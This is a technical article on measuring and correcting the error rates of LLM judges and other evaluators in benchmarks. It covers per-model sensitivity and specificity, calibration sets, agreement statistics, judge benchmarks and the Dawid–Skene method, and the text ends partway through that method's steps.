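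Fiedler then compared two real models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Qwen 2.5 7B served as the existing model, with labelled answers, and Gemma 3 12B as the new model, without any. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. The letter the model had chosen determined the true label.

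On biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, with 76.6% against Qwen's 71.8%. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels used for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
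| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw gap already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction divided it by Qwen's J of 0.38, so readers would have concluded with great confidence that Qwen was far better. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared correction changed the raw gap from −11.5 points to −21.8. PPI++ gave the right leader but exaggerated its lead. In three of the four versions Fiedler ran, the interval lay entirely above the true lead of 4.8 points.

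The measured rates suggest that judge error distorted the comparison between Qwen and Gemma mainly through differences in sensitivity, although Fiedler stresses the judges' low specificity on Gemma's answers. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, a difference that lowered Gemma's raw score by about 19 points. Its specificity was low for both models, at 0.40 for Qwen and 0.35 for Gemma, and that difference raised Gemma's score by about one point.

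Some of those rejections may have been correct. A model can choose the right letter after faulty or incomplete reasoning, and a judge that assesses the reasoning should then reject the answer. Both judges rejected the same share of Gemma's correct answers, 25.4%, which would fit this explanation. If so, the judges and the answer key were partly measuring different things, but a reader who treated the judges' scores as accuracy would still have picked the wrong model.

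### Checking whether the error rates match

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval before sharing a correction. On biology, this would have given a clear warning, since the difference under Mistral Large was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. The check requires labels for both models, so sharing then saves much less labeling, though a judge that proves stable across a set of models may need fewer labels later.

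The shared correction can mislead even when the interval for the difference in J between two models includes zero. On mathematics, Gemma and Qwen were practically tied, at 73.8% and 73.5%, and that interval included zero for both judges. Yet under Mistral Large, Gemma was 4.6 points behind in the raw scores and 8.9 points behind after the shared correction, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. PPI++ estimated that Gemma was 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

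The difference in J can also be zero when the judge's errors reverse the ranking. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.7 on the stronger model's answers but 0.99 and 0.61 on the weaker model's. J is 0.6 for both, but the judge is more lenient towards the weaker model, which now leads by 81% to 78%.

Something similar happened with the engineering questions. Mistral Large rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma's, a clear difference. It also accepted slightly more of Gemma's correct answers, which made the difference in J smaller, and the interval for that difference included zero. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but the raw lead was 9.3 and the shared correction raised it to 20.8. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both error rates, but for comparisons it includes only the difference in J. Reporting the differences in sensitivity and specificity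 as well would be safer.

### Why a judge's error rates differ between models

Using one judge with fixed instructions for every model doesn't guarantee equal error rates. LLM judges respond to the length and presentation of an answer, and they can favour text that they or similar models wrote, as *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) notes in its study of medical exam questions. If the tested models differ in these respects, the judge's error rates for them will differ too.

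In a hypothetical example, a judge accepts 20% of short wrong answers and 50% of long ones. Two models each get 70% of questions right, but 80% of the first model's wrong answers are long, compared with 20% of the second's. The judge therefore accepts 44% of the first model's wrong answers and 26% of the second's, which adds 5.4 points more to the first model's score than to the second's. This happens even if the judge doesn't know which model wrote each answer. Lee and colleagues suggest using separate error rates for long and short answers, which would remove this bias only if nothing but length affected the judge's errors.

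A judge that prefers its own text would be more likely to accept its own answers, right or wrong. But judges don't always favour models from their own family. In Fiedler's test, Gemma 4 31B graded answers from an older Gemma model and a Qwen model. In all four subjects, it accepted a smaller share of the older Gemma's correct answers than of Qwen's. On biology, it underrated the older Gemma by about 10 points and overrated Qwen by about 6. The judges in this test were checking reasoning on questions with a correct answer. Favouritism may be more of a problem when a judge simply picks the answer it prefers.

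One precaution is to use a judge that is not among the models being compared. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Sonnet 5 mark free-text answers from other developers' models. A licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49. This is good evidence that the judge was accurate overall, but the sample contained at most five answers from any one model, far too few to tell whether the judge erred more often on some models than on others.

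*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It tests whether models give harmful help when requests are disguised and tailored to a particular country. GPT-5.2 was the main judge, and the models it marked included GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, from the same developer. GPT-5.2 agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 responses, but that figure pools all the models, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 marked models from its own developer more leniently.

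### What happens to rankings when the marks change

Wrong labels can change how models rank. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten widely used test sets in 2021. According to Nananukul and Kejriwal's summary of the results, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and a few percent more errors could reverse the ranking of two models. More recent studies have corrected labels, removed questions or added errors, then compared the rankings.

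In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) re-marked part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier model failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet, a standard image collection whose validation images people have since relabelled. For 32% of the matched ImageNet images with a clear verdict, none of the answers the benchmark accepted was correct.

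The effect on scores depended on how Guo applied the new labels. Adding the correct classes to the accepted answers raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%, but models still got credit for matching original labels that were wrong. When Guo accepted only classes that people had found in the image, and left out images with no such class, the same model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for 26% of its original errors and lost it for 13% of its original successes, which nearly cancelled out.

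The ranking changed less. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.93 between the original and strictly corrected rankings, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. If there were no ties, about 180 of the 5,253 pairs among the 103 models (3.5%) swapped order. On a separate sample of 598 images from the whole benchmark, tau was 0.90, but LLM judges supplied some of those corrections, and they had missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

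A comparison between groups of models was less stable. Guo measured how image–text models performed on ImageNet-Hard, allowing for their accuracy on ordinary images. They scored 3.7 points below expectation with the original answers and 2.1 points above it with corrected answers for the whole benchmark. On the half that people had relabelled, the figure rose from −12.5 to −8.4, so the models were still below expectation. An image–text model had helped propose the corrected classes for the other half, so those corrections may have favoured such models.

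In the medical study, Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Opus 5.5 to check 612 answer keys from a pool of 3,076 questions. After a second review, 125 questions remained suspect. Removing them raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and left their order unchanged, except that two previously tied DeepSeek models ended up 0.3 points apart. No clinicians confirmed the suspected faults.

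That result is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Every model had missed 65 of the 125 removed questions, and removing a question that every model missed can't change their order. Only the other 60 could change it, and they all came from questions on which the four leading models disagreed. The audit left unchecked more than 1,000 questions on which the leaders agreed but some weaker models differed. It is therefore most informative about the order of the four leaders, whose confidence intervals overlapped on every benchmark anyway.

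Choi and colleagues tested their rankings by flipping labels at random 1,000 times, at rates based on how often the judge and the human annotators had disagreed, and also at higher rates. The average Spearman correlation with the original ranking (another measure that is 1 for identical orders) was between 0.933 and 0.975. Random flips mostly reproduce the case of equal error, in which the order should stay the same on average. The models' attack success rates were also very far apart, ranging from 2.8% to 98.8% among the ten leading models. Choi and colleagues say that the simulation doesn't rule out systematic bias.

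In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found larger shifts. They used LLM judges to check twelve multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing questions, such as having one right answer and plausible wrong ones. Models tended to score lower on questions that broke several rules, and removing badly written questions changed the rankings by more than chance would explain.

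This finding shows that a ranking can depend on which questions quality control removes, but it doesn't establish that the original order was wrong. Some of the rules concern style, such as sorting numerical options, and every question in the HellaSwag benchmark broke at least two rules. The remaining questions may also test somewhat different skills from those removed. When deciding whether a question broke a rule, the best LLM judges agreed with a human annotator only about four times in five.

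### Trusting the order more than the level

A common view is that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring how good they are. The ImageNet-Hard results support this view because the best model's score rose by either 8 points or 1 depending on the method, while most pairs of models kept their order. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote a book on benchmarks, believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable. He has also studied why they have driven progress anyway. One reason could be that researchers choosing between two methods only need to know which is better.

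But a high rank correlation across many models is weak evidence that an evaluator can correctly rank two similar ones. Most pairs among 103 models are far enough apart that few evaluators would reverse them, and these pairs keep the correlation high. Fiedler compared two models with similar performance on four subjects, using two judges. The raw scores put the wrong model ahead in five of the eight comparisons. The true gap was at most 4.8 points, and two of the five reversals were in mathematics, where it was only 0.3 points.

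A fixed answer key can favour models that have learned its mistakes, but unlike an LLM judge, it isn't affected by the length or style of a response. The stability of rankings on ImageNet-Hard is therefore weak evidence about leaderboards that rely on LLM judges.

One can calculate how much an evaluator's error rates would have to differ between two models to produce the observed lead. If the models score 78% and 72%, and about 70% of the second model's answers are correct, a difference of 0.2 in specificity or 0.09 in sensitivity would explain the entire lead. Fiedler measured differences of up to 0.16 in specificity and 0.24 in sensitivity between just two models, so without labels from both models, a 6-point lead under an LLM judge could easily be false. A 30-point lead would require a difference of 0.43 if sensitivity alone explained it, well above any difference in those tests.

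## Testing an evaluator against trusted labels

Correcting a score or checking whether a lead is real requires knowing the evaluator's error rates. To measure them, experts mark a sample of answers the evaluator has already marked. This sample becomes the calibration set.

### Building a calibration set

Suppose the judge from the running example has marked 1,000 answers from one model, and there is money for experts to mark 200. The simplest design is to draw the 200 at random. Two experts mark each answer without seeing the judge's verdict, since seeing it may sway them, and a third expert settles their disagreements. If the experts find 133 answers correct and the judge accepted 120 of them, its sensitivity is 120/133, or 90%. If it rejected 47 of the 67 wrong answers, its specificity is 70%. The margin of error is about 5 points for sensitivity and 11 for specificity. The second is larger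 partly because the sample contains fewer wrong answers than correct ones.

A random sample of 200 answers from a model that gets 95% of questions right would include only about ten wrong ones. A judge that rejects nine of those ten could have a specificity anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

To find more wrong answers, the experts could mark 100 answers that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. For the judge in the running example, they would find about 86 correct answers among the passes and 22 among the fails. These counts give a sensitivity of 86/108 (80%) and a specificity of 78/92 (85%), although the real rates are 90% and 70%. The estimates are off because fails make up half the sample, while the judge failed only 300 of the 1,000 answers and passed 700. Counting each passed answer seven times and each failed answer three times corrects the rates.

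Lee and colleagues propose dividing the calibration set between correct and wrong answers so that the corrected score's interval is as short as possible. By their variance formula, the best split for the judge in the running example is nearly even when the true score is 66.7%, and about six correct answers to each wrong one when it is 90%. Labels split six to one would be a poor choice for reuse on a weaker model, where specificity matters more.

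*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), a study of bias in language models, shows how checks on an evaluator can be inadequate. The researchers used an automatic labeller to sort responses into "unfair", "fair" and "unclassifiable". For one model, they measured the labeller's agreement with humans on the same responses they had used to adjust it, which biased the figure upward. For another, Llama, they used the labeller to score ten sets of output from the model with some components disabled, but had never checked it on such output. They later had people label a fresh sample of 120 responses blind. The labeller agreed with them on 104 responses overall (87%), but agreement was lower on the responses that people called fair (18 of 25, or 72%) than on those they called unfair (83 of 91, or 91%).

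The labels must also be trustworthy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested code-quality judges against labels for 54 reference items, but human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts had labelled the other 39. The researchers acknowledge that their agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

A judge's error rates on one collection may not apply to another that looks similar. Guo used two AI judges to estimate how many labels were wrong in the half of ImageNet-Hard that people hadn't relabelled. The corrected estimate ranged from 42% to 87% using judge error rates from four sets of ImageNet images, and was 48% using rates measured against human labels. Together, the judges caught most of the wrong labels in that half but almost none in another image set, ImageNet-A.

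In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) advise including responses from several models in the labelled set, so that it can reveal biases specific to one of them. A simple way to check whether the labelled set represents the remaining answers is to compare the two on length, subject and the judge's pass rate. A clear difference suggests that it may not, but a match doesn't prove that the judge's error rates are the same on both.

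### Accuracy, kappa and Youden's J

Many studies summarize a calibration set as a single figure. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of answers on which the evaluator and the trusted labels agree. Another is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that would arise if the two sets of marks had nothing to do with each other:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

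The table shows both figures, along with J, for an evaluator whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9.

| | Half the answers are correct | 95% of the answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82.4% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the right-hand column, the evaluator passes 86% of the answers. Two unrelated sets of marks with pass rates of 95% and 86% would agree 82.4% of the time, mostly because both would usually pass an answer. Kappa falls even though the evaluator is the same, because kappa depends on the sample as well as the evaluator. The fall is still informative, since only about a third of the evaluator's rejections are now correct. But a difference in kappa between two studies may reflect how hard the questions were.

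Accuracy, by contrast, can overstate how well a judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate when 90% of the answers are correct, but its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so Youden's J and Cohen's kappa are both 0.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), which ranks judges in the same order. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of these and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and the higher kappa, which works out at 0.42 against 0.38, but Judge A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). Collot and colleagues conclude that Judge A is better for comparing models, because the observed gap between two models is J times the true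 gap.

This argument leaves out the noise in the measured gap. The number of responses needed to detect a given difference is proportional to p(1 − p)/J², where p is the share of responses the judge flags. If two models break the rule about 8% of the time, Judges A and B need almost the same number of responses. At a violation rate of 30%, Judge B needs about a fifth more than Judge A. In the paper's other example, where 20% of responses are violations, one judge catches 25% of them with a specificity of 97.5%, and the other catches 20% with no false alarms. The first has the higher J but needs about a third more responses to separate two models with violation rates near 20%.

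Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations, each with three judges to choose from. Selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked the models in 75.2% of simulations, compared with 67.5% when selecting by accuracy. They drew the judges' error rates uniformly from 0 to 1, so half of the judges were worse than random. The advantage of balanced accuracy may therefore be smaller among judges that anyone would consider using.

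Reporting both error rates avoids much of the difficulty. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three language models score 996 science answers and counted an average score of at least 3 out of 4 as a pass. Readers can work out from the published figures that about a quarter of the answers were correct, and then calculate the specificity, J and pass rate.

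| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | J | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.845 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 25% |
| DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 26% |
| Qianwen | 0.830 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17% |

The accuracies differ by only 1.5 points, but Qianwen marked half of the correct answers wrong. It would have given these students a combined score of 17% instead of 25%. GPT's pass rate was right only because this group happened to be at GPT's crossover point.

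### Planting known errors

A random sample may contain few examples of the mistake that researchers are worried about. They can instead add known errors to good answers and check whether the evaluator detects them.

In an early example, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested five judges of that time with a checklist called FBI. GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers to 500 prompts and introduced errors of 22 kinds, such as replacing Poland with London or changing 2 + 3 = 5 to 2 + 3 = 6. Graduate students checked the altered answers. The final set had 1,884 answers with planted errors and 516 controls with harmless changes, such as paraphrases.

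The judges missed more than half of the errors on average. The results for GPT-4-Turbo as the judge show how much its instructions mattered:

| Instructions | Factual errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Harmless edits not penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score and explain it | 54% | 25% | 71% |
| Same, with a scoring rubric | 73% | 33% | 96% |
| Compare with the original answer | 11% | 4% | 63% |

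In the first two rows, an error counts as missed if the score stayed the same. In the third, it counts as missed if the altered answer still got full marks.

Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that the simpler instructions worked better than the rubric for scoring single answers, but the controls cast doubt on this. Without a rubric, the judge changed its score for 46% of the answers with factual errors and for 29% of the harmless edits, a difference of 17 points. With the rubric, the figures were 27% and 4%, a difference of 23 points. Much of the simpler prompt's apparent success at detecting errors was therefore probably unstable scoring. The rubric also produced a larger difference on reasoning and on following instructions, and a slightly smaller one on long-form writing.

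Controls also help identify a judge that is merely harsh. When Llama 3 70B had the original answer for comparison, it gave full marks to at most 5% of the answers with errors in any group, but also to only 13% of the harmless paraphrases.

These models are long out of date, but *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found a similar weakness in 2026. Researchers have also extended the approach to code. AXIOM, one of several newer judge tests cited in *RankJudge* (2026), alters programs according to fixed rules.

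Planted errors are useful for finding out what kinds of mistake a judge overlooks, and for comparing two sets of instructions before paying experts. But the miss rate on planted errors can't replace specificity in the correction formula, because real mistakes come in a different mix and may be harder to spot than a swapped place name. A judge that misses 54% of planted factual errors may accept a different share of a real model's wrong answers.

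### Benchmarks for judges

Several public benchmarks test judges directly. An influential one, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), uses hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept 350 questions for which it had produced both a correct and an incorrect answer. The judge has to pick the correct answer from each pair. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style does little to show which is correct.

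Each judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict. In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with a more elaborate one, and the best model, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, scored 81%. Tan and colleagues described GPT-4o as barely better than random guessing, but their 50% baseline assumes one guess per pair. A judge that guessed separately for each order would score about 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. A low score can therefore reflect inconsistency as well as failure to recognise the correct answer.

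JudgeBench is still in use. Norman and colleagues included it in a 2026 study that covered GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) cites a JudgeBench score of 78.6%, slightly below o3-mini's older score, for Jev 1.13, which belongs to a new category called decision models. That paper also uses two newer benchmarks, LongRewardBench to test judges on long texts and AgentRewardBench to test them on records of what AI agents did. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combines JudgeBench with RewardBench 2, which tests models that score answers, and LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell if an answer followed its instructions.

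Accuracy is a reasonable measure for tests like JudgeBench, since every pair has exactly one right choice. But a judge that picks the better of two answers 80% of the time may still be far too lenient when it grades answers one at a time, so a JudgeBench score doesn't measure the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The score also depends on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on pairs from GPT-4o, but only 45% on pairs it had written itself.

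Judging was about as hard as answering. GPT-4o solved 55% of the JudgeBench questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, and the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 65% and 64%. The two rates differed more within individual subjects, as models were better at judging mathematics than solving it and worse at judging code than writing it.

### When experts reasonably disagree

Using trusted labels means assuming that each answer has one correct label. Experts sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, which they can fix by checking again. But even after reading carefully, they may disagree about whether a comment is toxic or a reply is helpful. If a third expert breaks the tie, the final label hides the disagreement without resolving it.

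*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking raters for labels. Raters either pick one option (a forced choice) or tick every option that seems reasonable (a response set). Suppose 100 raters label a comment, and 30 think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30 think only "not toxic" is, and 40 would accept either. If those 40 pick "not toxic" in a forced choice, the comment counts as not toxic by 70 to 30. With response sets, 70 raters tick "toxic". A judge that flags the comment as toxic is therefore wrong by the first method but may be right by the second.

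Nobody can reconstruct the response sets from the forced choices alone, because 70 raters who firmly believed the comment was not toxic would have produced the same vote. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

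The researchers tested the effect on the choice of judge with Civil Comments, a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Those ratings combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who picked this option would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the judge that most often matched the majority vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also the best choice. At 30%, Sonnet's decisions to allow or suppress a comment matched people's in 55% of cases, against 84% for Mistral Small. The paper's headline claim that standard practice can pick a judge that performs 34% worse comes from this comparison.

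Measures designed for response sets can fail just as badly. When the assumed share was zero, one of them selected Mistral Small, whose decisions matched people's in only 6% of cases, compared with 61% for Sonnet. The right judge depended on the actual share, which the original ratings had not recorded.

This kind of disagreement also makes the true score depend on how divided answers are counted. Suppose all experts accept 60 of a model's 100 answers, all reject 25, and remain divided over 15 after discussion. The true score is 60% if an answer needs every expert's approval and 75% if it needs only one's. An observed score of 70% is then consistent with the experts' labels, as long as the judge marks the 85 settled answers correctly. Publishing all three shares is more informative than choosing a counting rule and reporting a single percentage. Removing the divided answers, as one might remove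 an ambiguous physics question, would leave out the cases that make toxicity or helpfulness difficult to judge.

There is some disagreement over whether to spend a labelling budget on more ratings per item or on more items. Guerdan and colleagues found that going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about comparisons with two outcomes, a large enough budget can be better spent on labelling new items than on relabelling old ones. Repeated ratings are needed to find out which answers divide people, but if nearly all disagreements are raters' mistakes, new items are likely to be more useful.

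### How many trusted labels a judge can save

A judge's marks can supplement trusted labels, but the saving has a limit. With an unlimited supply of judged answers, the best combination of the two reduces the number of trusted labels needed for a given precision by the share

J² × θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))

where θ is the true score and p the observed one. This is the square of the correlation between the judge's marks and the trusted marks. For the running judge, with a true score of 66.7% and an observed score of 70%, the saving is 38%.

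Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, no method of this kind can save more than half of the labels. For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge marks 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The most useful judge with that accuracy rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, and by the formula it saves 44% of the labels. An equally accurate judge that accepted some of the wrong answers would save less.

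The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply if the judge is more accurate than the model, for example because it has a good answer key. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98 would save 81% of the labels for the same model. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings smaller than the theoretical limit.

*The RAT* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result from evaluating systems that look up documents before answering. The researchers supplemented 200 human-marked samples with marks from an automated judge. The judge often accepted wrong answers, and its marks did little to reduce the uncertainty.

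Evaluators can also save labels by choosing carefully which answers to send to the experts. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, do this when the aim is to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores:

1. The judge and several other language models score every answer.
2. A program calculates how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores over the whole set.
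3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that the experts can afford to mark.
4. The experts mark the subset in which that correlation is closest to its value for the whole set.

Across 15 datasets and four measures of correlation, the method reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection. It reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer human labels, and saved as much as $1,041.67 in expert fees on one medical dataset. It beat random selection in 84% of comparisons when estimating the correlation, but in 65% when deciding only whether a judge was good enough to use.

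Metric Match assumes that if a subset is typical of the judge's agreement with other models, it is also typical of the judge's agreement with people. If all the models miss the same kind of error, a subset with too few such errors can still look typical. Unell and colleagues also accept a biased estimate to get a smaller average error. Two of their four measures, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, depend only on the order of the scores, so a judge that gave every answer one point too many could still get a perfect correlation. Correcting a benchmark score still requires the two error rates, and a random sample remains the safer way to estimate them.

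## Estimating reliability without trusted labels

Trusted labels are expensive, and some tasks have no experts available to supply them. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate an evaluator's reliability from marks alone, either by having it mark the same answers again or by comparing it with other evaluators. Most of these methods assume that the evaluators' errors are unrelated, which is often untrue of LLM judges.

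### Repeating one judge

The easiest check is to run a judge several times on the same answers. This measures its consistency but not its accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

Even measured consistency can be an artefact. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected 350,000 judgments, with three runs for each combination of model, question and judge. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the byte because the software that passed requests to the judges was returning stored responses. Anand noticed this only because the logs included an identifier for each response.

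Taking a majority vote over the repeats can make a judge worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, in one test, a small model accepted 79% of wrong answers and rejected about 12% of correct ones. With a majority vote over nine independent runs, it would accept 97% of the wrong answers.

The paper instead uses a latent class model, in which each answer belongs to one of two unseen groups with different acceptance rates. This requires only that Youden's J is above zero. But J is only 0.09 for the small model, so the two groups are hard to tell apart. They may also not correspond to correct and wrong answers, because a judge that rejects a correct paraphrase on every run gives it the same marks as a wrong answer.

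### Agreement among several judges

Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement among several raters. It resembles Cohen's kappa but allows any number of raters, including raters who marked only some of the answers:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is how often two marks on the same answer differ. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if someone shuffled all the marks among the answers. If judges pass 70% of answers overall, two shuffled marks differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If marks on the same answer differ 10.5% of the time, alpha is 0.75.

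Alpha does not show who is right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs from seven model families label three sets of language questions. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they pick the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. Alpha was almost the same on all three sets, at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.58, but the panel's majority vote was right on 72%, 78% and 89% of the items.

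### Splitting the variation in scores

Generalizability theory gives more detail than a single agreement figure. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that the theory splits error among sources such as raters, questions and occasions, whereas classical test theory has one undivided error term. Researchers can then predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters, questions or occasions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that with LLM judges, adding questions, prompt variants or repeats takes only more computing, so a benchmark designer can trade them off freely.

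Anand applies the theory to the question that leaderboards try to answer, which is how well scores distinguish between models. With one run per judge, and V for the variance from each source,

reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + error)

error = V(model × question)/questions + V(model × judge)/judges + V(rest)/(questions × judges)

V(model × question) is large when different models do well on different questions, and V(model × judge) is large when judges favour different models. A judge that is equally harsh to every model adds nothing to the error.

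The number of questions doesn't appear in the model × judge term, so adding questions can't raise the upper limit on a one-judge benchmark's reliability. The following hypothetical benchmark has variances of 0.2 for models, 0.05 for model × judge, 1 for model × question and 1 for the rest.

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 judge, 50 questions | 0.69 |
| 1 judge, 500 questions | 0.79 |
| 1 judge, unlimited questions | 0.80 |
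| 2 judges, 50 questions | 0.78 |

Adding a second judge here helps about as much as asking ten times as many questions. For MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, Anand estimated the one-judge limit at 0.80 using six current judges. Adding three others, including a deliberately weak one, lowered it to 0.60. On the same prompts, replacing a generic marking guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

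The result also depends on which models are tested, just as Zhu's coefficient depended on the set of answers. When Anand kept the same judges but included only ten current frontier models, which were harder to tell apart, differences between models accounted for just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four question sets.

The formula also counts a bias shared by all the judges as a real difference between models. If every judge favours long answers, models that write long answers get higher scores from all of them, which increases V(model) and therefore the reliability. Anand found a one-judge limit of 0.986 when judges compared two answers directly, even though a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Anand could measure this bias because the judges saw each pair in both orders.

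### Working out accuracy from agreement

With three judges, it is sometimes possible to calculate accuracy from agreement alone. Suppose that half of the answers are correct, that each judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, and that the judges err independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a₁ and a₂,

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

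Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1

Two judges give one equation with two unknowns, their accuracies. A third judge adds one unknown but two equations, which is enough to solve for all three.

| Judges | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the values for the two pairs that include judge 1, and dividing by the value for judges 2 and 3, leaves only judge 1:

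(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and judge 1's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the other two judges' accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates, so one also has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

If the assumptions hold, the method can save a lot of expert time. With 1,000 answers, it estimates judge 1's accuracy with a margin of error of about 5 points. Getting the same margin from trusted labels would take roughly 145 of them.

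Now suppose that judges 2 and 3 share some errors, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but both are wrong on 15% of answers instead of 6%, and they agree 80% of the time instead of 62%. The value for that pair rises from 0.24 to 0.6, so (2a₁ − 1)² falls to 0.256.

| Judge | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
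| 3 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The best judge now looks like the worst because it often disagrees with two judges that make the same mistakes. Marking more answers would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Judges are rarely equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates separate error rates for each. For right-or-wrong marks, it works as follows:

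1. Take the majority vote on each answer as a first guess at whether it is correct.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth, and calculate the share of correct answers and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to the more accurate judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

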